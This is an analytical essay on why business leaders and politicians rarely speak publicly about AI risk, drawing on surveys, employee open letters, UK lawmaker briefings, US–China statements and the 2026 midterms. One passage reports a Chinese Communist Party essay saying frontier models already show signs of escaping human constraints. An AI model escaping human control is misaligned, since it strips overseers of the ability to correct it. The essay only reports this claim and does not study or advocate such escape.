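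A bigger survey by PwC found similar doubts about senior leaders, though its questions on trust were not specifically about AI. PwC surveyed nearly 50,000 workers around the world in July and August 2025. According to FM magazine's *Workers generally at ease with tech; about half don’t trust senior leaders*, 51 per cent trusted senior executives and 58 per cent trusted their direct manager. Only half said top management did what it said it would do. More workers said they were curious about AI's effect on their role (50 per cent) than worried about it (26 per cent).

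Richard Edelman concludes that employers should rely on colleagues to talk to one another about AI instead of sending messages from the top. This is good advice for teaching people to use a new tool. But the people staff trust most are often those with the least information about job security. A colleague can't tell a call centre worker whether the company will close the department, and a direct manager may not know either.

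Gallup's *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years* (Harter, 2026) reports that fewer American workers know what their employer expects of them or feel that someone at work cares about them. Gallup sees this as a reason for companies to communicate well when they introduce AI, though its research doesn't show that AI caused the decline.

These surveys provide good evidence that people value advance notice and doubt they will get it. An executive who privately expects to cut jobs but tells staff nothing is therefore probably withholding something they want to know. The surveys provide less evidence on how much detail employees want, or whether they would prefer an uncertain forecast to none.

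### Candour about what the software could do

Researchers rarely ask employees whether they want their employer to be open about the risks of the AI it uses, and more often ask the public what it worries about. Bentley-Gallup (2025), an annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup, found that 83 per cent of American adults were concerned about companies using AI to make hiring decisions, 81 per cent about AI driving vehicles and 78 per cent about AI recommending medical advice. A nurse whose hospital uses AI to recommend medical advice has even more reason than the public to ask how often it is wrong. But someone who worries about medical AI may not want to hear about it from the hospital's chief executive.

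People mostly report worrying about present problems. In Just Capital's January survey, the public, investors and corporate leaders all ranked misinformation and malicious use as the top threats. Loss of control had fallen in the ranking since the previous autumn, which Just Capital thought might reflect greater realism. A change in the survey's list of threats explains the drop at least as well. The new list included "erosion of human oversight", which is so close in meaning to loss of control that respondents could have chosen it instead.

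A shop assistant who asks about AI risk is more likely to mean a chatbot that invents refund policies than human extinction. The employer can answer by explaining what the software does, what it gets wrong and who checks it, which requires no view on the distant future.

Staff may be interested in AI even if they ask few questions about it. In PwC's survey, 41 per cent of workers hesitated to speak openly with their manager because of trust problems. Jamie Gruman, a professor of organisational behaviour at the University of Guelph, told FM magazine that employees resist new technology less when they have a say in how the company uses it and when someone addresses their concerns about its damaging effects. On this view, leaders who want staff to accept AI have to disclose its faults and also listen to what staff say about them.

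Employees can also compare what leaders say about AI with what happens at work, so a speech about training will not persuade staff who have had none. A poll of workers, business leaders and the public by the Milken Institute (2026) and Harris found a widening gap between what business leaders say about being ready for AI and what their companies do.

None of this shows that most employees want a fuller account of AI's dangers. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of workers in ordinary companies.

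### Public stances and messages to staff

Bentley University and Gallup have asked Americans every year since 2022 whether businesses in general should take a public stance on current events. The share saying yes fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2023 (Marken and Nicola, *Fewer Americans Back Businesses Wading Into Current Events*) and then to 38 per cent (Gallup, *Americans Still Want Business to Stay Quiet on Public Policy*, 2024). It rose to 51 per cent in 2025 and was 47 per cent in May 2026, when Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults.

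The jump in 2025 is much too large to be chance, but the drop in 2026 is less certain. The 2025 figure has a margin of error of 2.8 points. If the 2026 figure has a similar margin, a four-point drop is right at the limit of what chance could produce.

Democrats are consistently more likely than Republicans to want businesses to speak out. In 2025, 71 per cent of Democrats and 33 per cent of Republicans did, according to Axios' *Americans now support corporate activism again* (2025). Support rose that year after Donald Trump returned to the White House, which may have made Democrats want companies to oppose him. That can't be the whole explanation, because support among Republicans also rose, from 22 per cent to 33 per cent.

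People are less keen to hear from their own employer. In 2025 the pollsters asked employed adults for the first time whether their employer should tell employees its stance on current events, and 60 per cent said no. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) found that most people still felt this way a year later.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 51 per cent who wanted businesses to take public stances. That question was about businesses in general speaking to the public, while this one was about people's own employers speaking to staff. Cynthia Clark, a professor of governance at Bentley, described the result in Bentley University's *More Americans want businesses to take a public stand* (2025) as people wanting companies, but not their own employers, to speak out. The survey doesn't quite show that, because an employee might be glad to see the company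 support a climate law in public, yet not want an email about it from the chief executive.

An email to all staff also reaches people who disagree with it and can't easily ignore it. This may affect their work, since freelancers in Burbano's study did less optional work when they disagreed with an employer's politics.

Employees made exceptions for four of the 12 subjects in the survey. Gallup's *Support for Businesses Taking a Public Stance Rebounds* gives the shares, and they are set beside the public's answers here:

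| Subject, 2025 | Adults who wanted businesses to take a public stance | Employed adults who wanted their employer to tell staff its stance |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 57% | 62% |
| Healthcare | 55% | 62% |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | 56% | 54% |
| Free speech | 58% | 52% |
| Climate change | 58% | 50% or less |
| International conflicts | 33% | 26% |
| Current events in general | 51% | 40% |

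Gallup explains that employers deal with mental health, healthcare and diversity when they hire people, write workplace policies and choose benefits. Employees can learn something about their own insurance from their company's position on healthcare. They were even more eager to hear from their employer about mental health and healthcare than the public was to hear from businesses. Free speech fits Gallup's explanation less well, though employees may want to know what they can say without losing their jobs.

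Employees were least interested in subjects far from their work. Twenty-nine per cent wanted to hear their employer's position on gun laws, 21 per cent on abortion and 17 per cent on religion, according to Crawford (2025), in *October Buzz*.

Marken and Nicola list all 12 subjects from 2023, and AI is not among them. It almost certainly wasn't a subject in 2025 either. Gallup and Crawford together name 11 of the 2025 subjects, and the remaining one was probably political candidates, which the survey had covered in both previous years. The pollsters ask about AI in a separate part of the survey, with questions about trust, jobs and particular uses of the technology.

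Any conclusion about AI from this series therefore rests on analogy. A company's plans for using AI are like its healthcare policy, because both directly affect its employees. The danger that AI might escape human control is more like climate change, a global problem that most employers can do little about. If the analogy is right, most employees want to hear about the plans, but many would rather not get a message about the danger. The analogy works less well at a frontier developer, because the danger is part of its business.

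In a Stanford business school survey of 2,800 Americans, respondents most wanted to hear from the heads of large companies about subjects at least loosely connected with running a business, including the environment and AI. Wahba (2026) reports the results in *Americans are growing tired of CEOs lecturing them on social issues*. Overall, 55 per cent thought these leaders should advocate on social and political issues, down from 65 per cent in 2018. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, the figure was 70 per cent.

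This is the best evidence that people want company heads to talk about AI in public, but it doesn't show what they want to hear. Someone interested in a chief executive's perspective on AI may want a warning about catastrophe, a prediction about jobs or advice about which skills to learn. The respondents were also members of the public, who may want different things as customers than as employees. David Larcker, one of the Stanford researchers, asked, "How much lecturing can people take?" and blamed the general decline on weariness.

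Edelman's 28-country survey suggests that people don't necessarily want a leader to pick a side. Asked what a business could do about a highly divisive issue to earn their trust, 35 per cent chose encouraging people to cooperate on solutions without taking a side. Another 28 per cent wanted the business to support the position true to its values, 13 per cent wanted it to support their own position, and only 13 per cent wanted it to take no public position. A chief executive who brought together people with different views on AI would fit the most popular answer better than one who avoided the subject.

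What leaders tell their staff also affects their public reputation. In the same survey, 51 per cent of people said that what employees say about a chief executive influences their opinion of that person, more than twice the share who named any other influence, such as interviews with journalists. A public speech about responsible AI may therefore do little good if the company's staff contradict it.

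### What staff at AI companies have asked for

Employees of frontier AI developers have more reason than bank clerks to care about long-term AI risks, because their work helps create those risks. They have also been much more open in asking their employers for candour, through a series of joint letters.

The best-known letter followed a scandal at OpenAI. In May 2024 journalists revealed that the company had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting AI, had already refused to sign, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He kept the shares in the end, but his willingness to lose them was good evidence that he meant what he said.

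On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that the public doesn't, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They wanted companies to promise four things:

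- not to make or enforce agreements that stop people criticising the company over risks
- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other methods have failed

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and safety committee. But it did not adopt the four promises as written. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI had withheld their names, which suggests they did not think open criticism was safe.

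The signatories wanted the freedom to speak for themselves more than they wanted speeches from their chief executives. Employees would need that freedom less if leaders were candid about the risks, but they would still need it in case leaders were wrong or stopped being candid.

California's SB 53 later gave AI workers part of what the letter asked for. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices something alarming may not be protected.

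In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked California's governor to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill he later vetoed. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons. Some of them were publicly disagreeing with employers that opposed the bill.

Another letter came out of Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War in February 2026. Several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to follow Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department within days. Altman said it included limits on both uses, but critics doubted how firm they were.

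In July 2026, 1,386 employees appealed to the US government. Their appeal may have made it easier for the heads of the four biggest laboratories to back a slower pace that September, by showing that many of their own staff would approve. But Amodei gave other reasons for his own appeal, so there is no good evidence that the employees changed his mind.

The rise from 13 signatories to 1,386 in two years is a poor measure of how much concern has grown, because AI companies hired thousands of people in that time. The letters also made different demands, and a request to the government is easier to sign than a complaint about one's employer. Staff who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the text.

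Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of this problem because they also reach people who would never sign a letter. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concluded from an earlier University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers that they were not generally concerned about an existential threat.

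Both results can be right. AI advanced quickly between the surveys, and a researcher may want AI development to slow down because of cyberattacks or lost jobs without expecting extinction. Neither survey is a sample of AI companies' staff, since many researchers work at universities. Still, the surveys suggest that the signatories' concerns are common in the field, but that a letter about catastrophe doesn't represent everyone who works on AI.

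The letters are strong evidence that a substantial group of employees at AI companies want openness about risk, and that some also want public advocacy. They are much weaker evidence of what the typical employee wants.

### The survey in which 82 per cent had kept quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a communications agency. In the survey, 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 per cent said they feared being blacklisted by the industry, and 40 per cent said they feared losing shares in the company. Many said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position.

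It is unclear how many people Movchan surveyed or how it found them. With 100 randomly chosen respondents, the 82 per cent would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points, and with 1,000 about 2.4. But if Movchan invited people through its own contacts or an advertisement about AI safety, the result could be far from the truth however many replied. The result also depends on who counted as an AI worker, because a safety researcher at Anthropic and a salesperson at a company that makes an AI note-taking app know very different things about catastrophic risk.

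Even a perfect sample would not support the headline. Movchan asked about concerns over "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the 82 per cent would include both an engineer who didn't mention that a demonstration made a product look better than it was and one who didn't say that a model might help someone build a weapon. The question also covered any meeting the person had ever attended, so staying silent once was enough to be counted.

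The other answers suggest that many of the concerns were not about employer dishonesty. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do. If the same people answered both questions, at least 57 per cent of them had kept quiet about a concern but did not think their company overstated its AI.

Movchan also has an interest in the result, because an agency that advises companies on communication benefits if they believe an honest public position will keep their staff from leaving. Edelman has a similar interest in surveys about trust, but it publishes its sample sizes, dates and questions, so readers can judge the results.

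Some of Movchan's findings are plausible. Seventy-two per cent of its respondents said they would support a pause in AI capabilities, which is not drastically different from the majority of researchers in Sandle's report who favoured slowing or stopping. Fear of losing shares also fits what happened at OpenAI in 2024. It is reasonable to believe some AI workers keep quiet about safety, but the 82 per cent should not be used to estimate how many do.

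### Why fewer people quit than say they would

Even if Movchan's sample were excellent, there would be reason for caution about the claim that many AI workers would leave for a more honest company. A 2000 meta-analysis by Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner found a correlation of roughly 0.4 between intending to quit and quitting. Intentions do predict who leaves, but many people who say they will quit end up staying.

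One reason is that people give up nothing by answering a survey. When asked whether they would leave for a more honest company, they can imagine that one exists, wants to hire them and pays as much. In practice they have to find one, pass its interviews and perhaps move house. Staff at AI companies may also lose shares by leaving early, and foreign workers may depend on their employer for a visa. People also like to think of themselves as people who would resign on principle.

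Suppose 40 of a company's 100 engineers say they would leave for a more honest employer. If half of them start looking, half of those get a suitable offer and half of those accept it, five leave. These proportions are invented, but they show how the number of people who leave can be much smaller than the number who say they would.

Movchan's own findings also suggest this, since someone who won't raise a concern in a meeting for fear of losing shares is unlikely to give up those shares by resigning.

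Threats to quit can influence a company before anybody leaves. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. He was back within days. Nobody knows how many employees would have left. They were in an unusually strong position because Microsoft had offered them jobs and they were threatening to leave together. An engineer who objects to a chief executive's silence on AI risk normally has neither advantage.

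Some people do leave over safety. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Losing someone like him can hurt a developer more than losing five ordinary engineers, so even a few resignations may matter.

Recruits may be easier to lose than existing staff, because they have no shares to give up and can apply elsewhere. Just Capital cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which about 40 per cent of young workers said they had turned down a potential employer that didn't match their ethics or beliefs. Reports of past decisions are better evidence than predictions, but people may remember a decision as more principled than it was, and Deloitte did not ask whether the employer's position on AI played a part.

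## Why elected leaders and officials say little

A chief executive who fears AI can ask the government to act. A minister who voices the same fear is part of the government, so reporters will ask what she is going to do. Her warning makes her look negligent if she has no plan, and any plan needs the support of colleagues who may want to spend the money on hospitals instead.

### Voters, parties and rival states

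Preventing a disaster wins few votes, even when voters know the danger well. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared American counties' votes in presidential elections with federal disaster spending there. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation, although the paper estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A president who prevented an AI catastrophe might get just as little credit, because voters would never see the catastrophe.

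The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians try harder to avoid blame than to win credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. That motive usually favours silence about a disputed danger, but it could also favour speaking, since voters will find it harder to blame someone who warned them.

Parties limit what their members can say. British ministers must defend the government's policy in public even if they argued against it in private, and backbench MPs depend on party leaders for promotion. A Republican in Congress who warns about AI contradicts a president who called such warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). The administration has also staked its economic programme on the AI industry, as Rouhandeh (2026) notes in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money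 in the midterms*.

Rivalry with other countries also gives leaders a reason to stay quiet. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump wrote in September 2026. To someone who believes that, warning about AI's dangers can sound like arguing that the country should let a rival win. But a leader can want to win and still acknowledge the danger. John F. Kennedy told the United Nations in 1961 that everyone on Earth lived under a nuclear sword of Damocles, while his government was building more missiles.

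Politicians have also had reason to fear ridicule. In March 2023, reporters in the White House briefing room laughed when one of them asked about Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that AI would kill everyone. That fear should be weaker now that American and Chinese leaders discuss superintelligence at summits.

Officials sometimes know things they can't repeat, because they learned them from intelligence agencies or from companies that let government testers examine unreleased models. Secrecy better explains why officials give few details than why they say nothing, since they can call a danger serious without describing the test that revealed it.

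### Fear of causing panic

In February 2020 Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the new coronavirus was deadlier than even a severe flu. In March he told Woodward that he had played it down in public "because I don't want to create a panic". He may have had other motives, such as the coming election, and the danger was a pandemic, not AI. But heads of government rarely admit on tape that they held back their view of a danger to avoid panic.

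Sociologists who study disasters have found that mass panic is rare. Enrico Quarantelli, one of the first to study it systematically, defined panic in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) as acute fear and loss of self-control, followed by flight in which people ignore their ties to others and the consequences. He thought it required unusual conditions, in which people believed they might soon be trapped and felt powerless and alone.

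Even crowds that seem to have panicked often did not. After eleven people died in a crush outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in 1979, newspapers described a selfish stampede. Norris Johnson (1987), in *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"*, studied what survivors had told the police and found that many had tried to help the people around them for as long as they could move.

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent an alert to people's phones about an incoming ballistic missile, and took 38 minutes to correct it. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later analysed Twitter posts about the alert. Before the correction, people passed on the news, tried to check it and expressed fear. Afterwards, many wrote that they no longer trusted the authorities. Twitter posts are an incomplete record of what people did, but they suggest that a mistaken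 warning damages trust more than public order.

A speech about AI meets almost none of Quarantelli's conditions for panic, because the danger is not minutes away and there is no exit to rush for. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in October 2023 that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. There was no panic, but he also said that people did not need to lose sleep over it, so his speech is weak evidence of how they would react to a blunter one.

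Investors are easier to frighten than the public. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that technology shares fell sharply after the November elections because investors feared Democrats would slow data centre construction. If a president announced a plan to slow AI development, shares could fall much further. That is a good reason to prepare such an announcement carefully, but it has little to do with whether the public can cope with bad news.

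### Reassurance and trust in government

Governments can also lose trust by trying too hard to keep people calm. In the early 1990s British ministers told the public that beef was safe despite BSE, or "mad cow disease". In March 1996 they announced that the disease had probably spread to people. Lord Phillips's public inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, because it had believed the risk was remote. But the inquiry also found that the government's campaign of reassurance had been a mistake and had left people feeling betrayed.

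BSE is more like AI than a fire is, because its danger emerged slowly and experts were unsure about it. But a minister who has said nothing about AI has less to take back than one who promised it was safe.

Many people doubt that governments can manage AI. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Among Americans, 44 per cent did and 47 per cent did not. Some listeners would therefore dismiss an official's warning, although officials, unlike technology companies, have no AI models to sell. In Bryson Gillette's poll, Americans preferred that government regulators, rather than technology companies, decide whether to develop expert-level AI.

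### Briefing British lawmakers

The most detailed account of what legislators say about AI in private comes from Leticia García Martínez, a campaigner at ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. She briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. About a third sat in the House of Commons, about a third in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

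*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the lawmakers briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot now and then. An MP typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers had no staff. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian who had just heard about the risks replied that a company's board would stop any system that was too dangerous.

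Most of these people had hardly thought about AI and were not hiding a fear of it. Most executives outside the AI industry probably haven't thought much about it either.

After each briefing, García Martínez asked lawmakers to support a short public statement, and one in three did. MPs and staff had warned ControlAI at the start that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The wording made signing easier than they expected. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so signatories do not have to predict extinction themselves. They do have to agree that superintelligence would compromise national security, and to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which the government had already promised.

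García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had given 126 briefings directly to parliamentarians, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. If a third of the first 70 signed, the campaign had about 24 supporters in May 2025. It gained at least 76 more while she gave another 55 or so briefings. Even if everyone at those later briefings signed, about 20 supporters must have come from somewhere else.

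García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win because they saw more risk in taking a stance. Numbers then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, after which supporters began introducing their colleagues and each new signature took less work. This fits Granovetter's threshold model, in which cautious people wait until enough others have acted. But her colleagues also held meetings, constituents wrote to their MPs, and she thinks deepfakes and the speed of AI progress made the subject harder to ignore.

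García Martínez's account of her own campaign calls for some caution because she is an advocate, and because lawmakers who agree to a 45-minute meeting about AI are probably more open to the subject than those who don't reply. But she knows that parliamentarians are polite, so she measures support by signatures, which anyone can check, rather than by compliments. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers had backed the campaign by July 2026. That is still fewer than one in ten members of Britain's legislatures.

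Nobody knows why two-thirds of the first group didn't sign. Some may have disagreed or feared ridicule. Others may have felt powerless, like the parliamentarian who told García Martínez that he or she could go home "very aware and still not know what to do". Party seems to have had little effect on how meetings went. She found that a lawmaker's background, such as having a computer science degree or a child who works in technology, mattered more.

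There is less evidence of lawmakers who are worried in private and silent in public. The clearest example is Nate Soares's report that members of Congress praised his book but would not endorse it, and he is an advocate too. Officials may find it easier to speak after leaving office. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among its supporters, and its campaign began only after he had left that post. But Peter Kyle spoke publicly while he was Britain's technology secretary, telling the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

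### What Trump and Xi have said

Trump often talks about superintelligence, but he uses the word to mean artificial intelligence as a whole, while campaigners use it for a future machine that could overpower humanity. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that he was renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). The White House told reporters that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed days later to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Counting his mentions of superintelligence as warnings would therefore reverse his position.

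Trump has mostly been reassuring about the danger of AI. He wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, and that the government already has tremendous power over the companies. Yet he and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, due to begin by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Setting up a safety channel is a mild acknowledgement of risk, but Trump still rejected international rules, according to the 19 November Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

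Xi has put more emphasis on control. According to China's official account of the September talks, he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

In November the Chinese Communist Party went further in *Qiushi*, its journal of theory. An essay there, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

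The essay is good evidence that the party now permits this kind of talk. It is weaker evidence of what Xi privately believes, since China is behind in computing power and would gain if fear of AI persuaded American companies to slow down. The party also decides who may speak, so the silence of a Chinese executive such as DeepSeek's founder may reflect an instruction, while a British MP's usually doesn't.

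### Members of Congress

American legislators became more vocal in 2026, although some of their work on AI safety began in private. On 10 September Semafor reported that the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune. The public learned of the talks from Semafor's unnamed sources rather than from a speech. LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that these sources described the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon as a large part of the motive. Thune, the leader of the Senate's Republicans, was discussing such a bill days before Trump called the warnings a conspiracy.

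Politicians who do mention extinction often quote somebody else, as the British statement does. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in October Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Anthropic's own warning of existential risk when she criticised its plan for a record share sale. A campaign advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Quoting an expert lets a politician raise the subject without having to defend the forecast. It also gives company heads who warn in public an influence they may not notice.

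Congress is likely to hear more about AI in 2027, though not mainly about extinction. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) groups the investigations that lawmakers have promised under ten headings, including Nvidia and chips, data centres, and the White House's ties to industry. Catastrophic risk has no separate heading, though it could come up under AI companies and policy. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects questions about how developers test models before release, and advises companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. Some executives who have avoided discussing AI risk may soon have to answer lawmakers' questions about it.

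### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November. WilmerHale notes that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Voters backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

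Few people chose a candidate mainly because of AI. Hashim and colleagues cite a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which less than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent called AI the country's most important problem. The second question is broader, since someone can consider a problem the country's most important and still base their vote on another issue, such as food prices.

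Brad Carson, who leads a network of groups that support candidates in favour of AI safety, argues that a small number of voters with intense views can still matter. In a House race with 300,000 votes, 0.5 per cent is 1,500 people. If, hypothetically, 80 per cent of them favoured the candidate with the stronger position on AI, that candidate would gain a net 900 votes, enough to decide only a very close race. Even unanimous support would bring only 1,500.

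Politicians have feared the industry's money more than they have feared these voters. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and counts OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its largest donors. Public First, Carson's network, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

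| Race | Industry side | Pro-safety side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District, June | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores came second |
| Senate, South Carolina, November | $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham | No figure given | Graham lost |

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The pro-safety side outspent the industry by nearly two to one. His defeat is therefore weak evidence that acting on AI risk hurts politicians. Because the two candidates held similar positions, the result also can't show how voters would treat a candidate with the opposite position.

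The South Carolina result is just as hard to interpret. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and the industry's money may have helped make the nickname stick. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas that night, so Graham might have lost anyway.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the next morning that the industry's groups had failed while pro-safety groups "won big", and expected Congress to fear industry money less. The claim about the results is better supported than the prediction about Congress. Stan, citing Fortune's count of the closest races, notes that most Republicans backed by either side lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and its donors can give more before 2028. Even so, Altman had said in October that AI money in politics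 was clearly not working.

The midterms make fear of losing votes a much weaker excuse for silence. A politician who criticises data centres or publicly worries about jobs and AI now seems to run little electoral risk, and may gain support. Rouhandeh cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75 per cent of people had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. Very few candidates warned of extinction, so there is far less evidence about how such warnings affect votes. Measuring their effect would require comparing candidates who mentioned catastrophe with candidates of the same party in similar seats who didn't, because almost any Democratic message would have looked successful in 2026.

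### What civil servants expect of ministers

No published survey appears to have asked civil servants what they want ministers to say about long-term AI risks. The closest evidence is about the use of AI tools at work. *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 938 public service professionals in Britain, including teachers, doctors and social workers. Twenty-two per cent were using generative AI, but only 32 per cent thought their workplace had clear guidance on it. This suggests that many would welcome practical instructions from above, but it doesn't show whether they want a minister to discuss the loss of human control.

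Civil servants are also harder to hear from than staff at AI companies. Employees of Google and OpenAI have signed open letters urging their leaders to speak, but British officials can't easily do the same with ministers because they must remain politically impartial.
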